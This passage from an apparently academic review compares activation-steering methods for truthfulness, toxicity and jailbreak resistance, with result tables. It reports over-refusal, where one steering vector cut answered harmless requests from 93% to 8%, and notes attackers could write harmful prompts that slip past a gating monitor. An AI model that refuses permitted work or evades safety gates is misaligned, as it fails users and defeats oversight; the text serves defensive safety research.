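| Llama-3-8B | 68.9 | 68.1 | 72.7 | 81.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.5 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 74.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 27.9 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 57.2 |
| Average | 60.1 | 66.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |

IDEEA beat ITI by about 9 points on average, which suggests that tailoring the direction helps. But a developer who chose the best fixed method for each model would have done almost as well. This comparison slightly favors the fixed methods because it uses the test results to pick the best one. A second version of IDEEA scored highest on Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, so choosing between the two versions would widen IDEEA's advantage.

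On prompts designed to provoke toxic replies, steering with a single fixed feature from a sparse autoencoder produced more safe replies than either version of IDEEA. Llama-3-8B replied safely to 74% of the prompts without steering, 79% and 85% with the two versions of IDEEA, and 92% with the fixed feature. The test measured only safety, so some of the fixed feature's advantage could come from unhelpful replies.

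Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FineSteer*, combine tailored vectors with a gate. The gate compares the prompt's activations with those of prompts known to need steering. If they are similar enough, the system blends several steering vectors, with weights that depend on the prompt. The researchers removed each part in turn on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Version | Truthful answers | Jailbreaks resisted (one type) | School mathematics |
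|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.4% | 4% | 97% |
| Gate with one average vector | 50.9% | 88% | 94% |
| Tailored vectors without the gate | 54.8% | 97% | 34% |
| Gate with tailored vectors | 54.3% | 97% | 95% |

The tailored vectors beat the average vector by 9 points against this type of jailbreak and by about 3 points on truthfulness. But an average vector isn't necessarily the best fixed vector. BiPO, which trains a single vector, resisted 99.7% of jailbreaks across seven types, and FineSteer resisted 99.3%. On Llama-3.1-8B, BiPO resisted 99.0% and FineSteer 98.1%.

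Because BiPO has no gate, it cut the share of harmless requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 93% to 8%, while FineSteer kept it at 91%. The results don't include a test of BiPO's vector behind FineSteer's gate. Since the gate provides most of the protection for harmless requests, one fixed vector behind it might defend against jailbreaks as well as FineSteer does.

Tailoring seems to matter more for truthfulness. On Llama-3-8B, 62% of answers were truthful with FineSteer and 49% with BiPO. Weng and colleagues suggest that false answers have many causes, while a single direction is enough to make a model refuse. If so, tailoring the vector will help most when the model must give a good answer, and will help little when a refusal is acceptable.

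IDEEA and FineSteer both choose steering vectors by how activations are arranged, on the assumption that similar inputs need similar corrections. Neither learned from the measured effect of steering on each input. Because they choose only among steering vectors, they don't test whether activations can show when retrieval or escalation would work better.

### From correct answers to safe ones

The methods in these studies apply directly to safety, but the results may not. One reason is that errors on a quiz all count the same, while harmful replies and needless refusals are not equally bad. Suppose steering leaves 2% of replies harmful on one kind of request and 10% on another, while refusing prevents all harm but never helps the user. If a harmful reply is 20 times as bad as a refusal, steering is better for the first kind and refusing is better for the second, so a selection rule is useful.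 If a harmful reply is 100 times as bad, refusing is better for both, so choosing between them for each request doesn't help.

Repairing failed reasoning also requires knowing that an attempt failed. Code may produce an error message, but a harmful reply usually looks like any other, and the user may see it before anyone judges it. A safety system therefore has to choose an intervention earlier or hold the reply back while checking it.

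A benchmark measures average performance on a fixed set of inputs, but an attacker can search for prompts that make a selection rule pick the wrong intervention. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that someone might write harmful prompts that FineSteer's gate doesn't detect. An intervention applied to every input has no gate to evade, although an attacker can still look for prompts on which it fails.

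Choosing an intervention for each benchmark from a small labelled sample might carry over better. For example, a deployer could test several interventions on medical questions and use the best one for that subject, without a probe. But unsafe replies are often rare, so the sample would have to be much larger than 20. If 2% of replies were unsafe without an intervention, about two-thirds of random samples of 20 would contain none.
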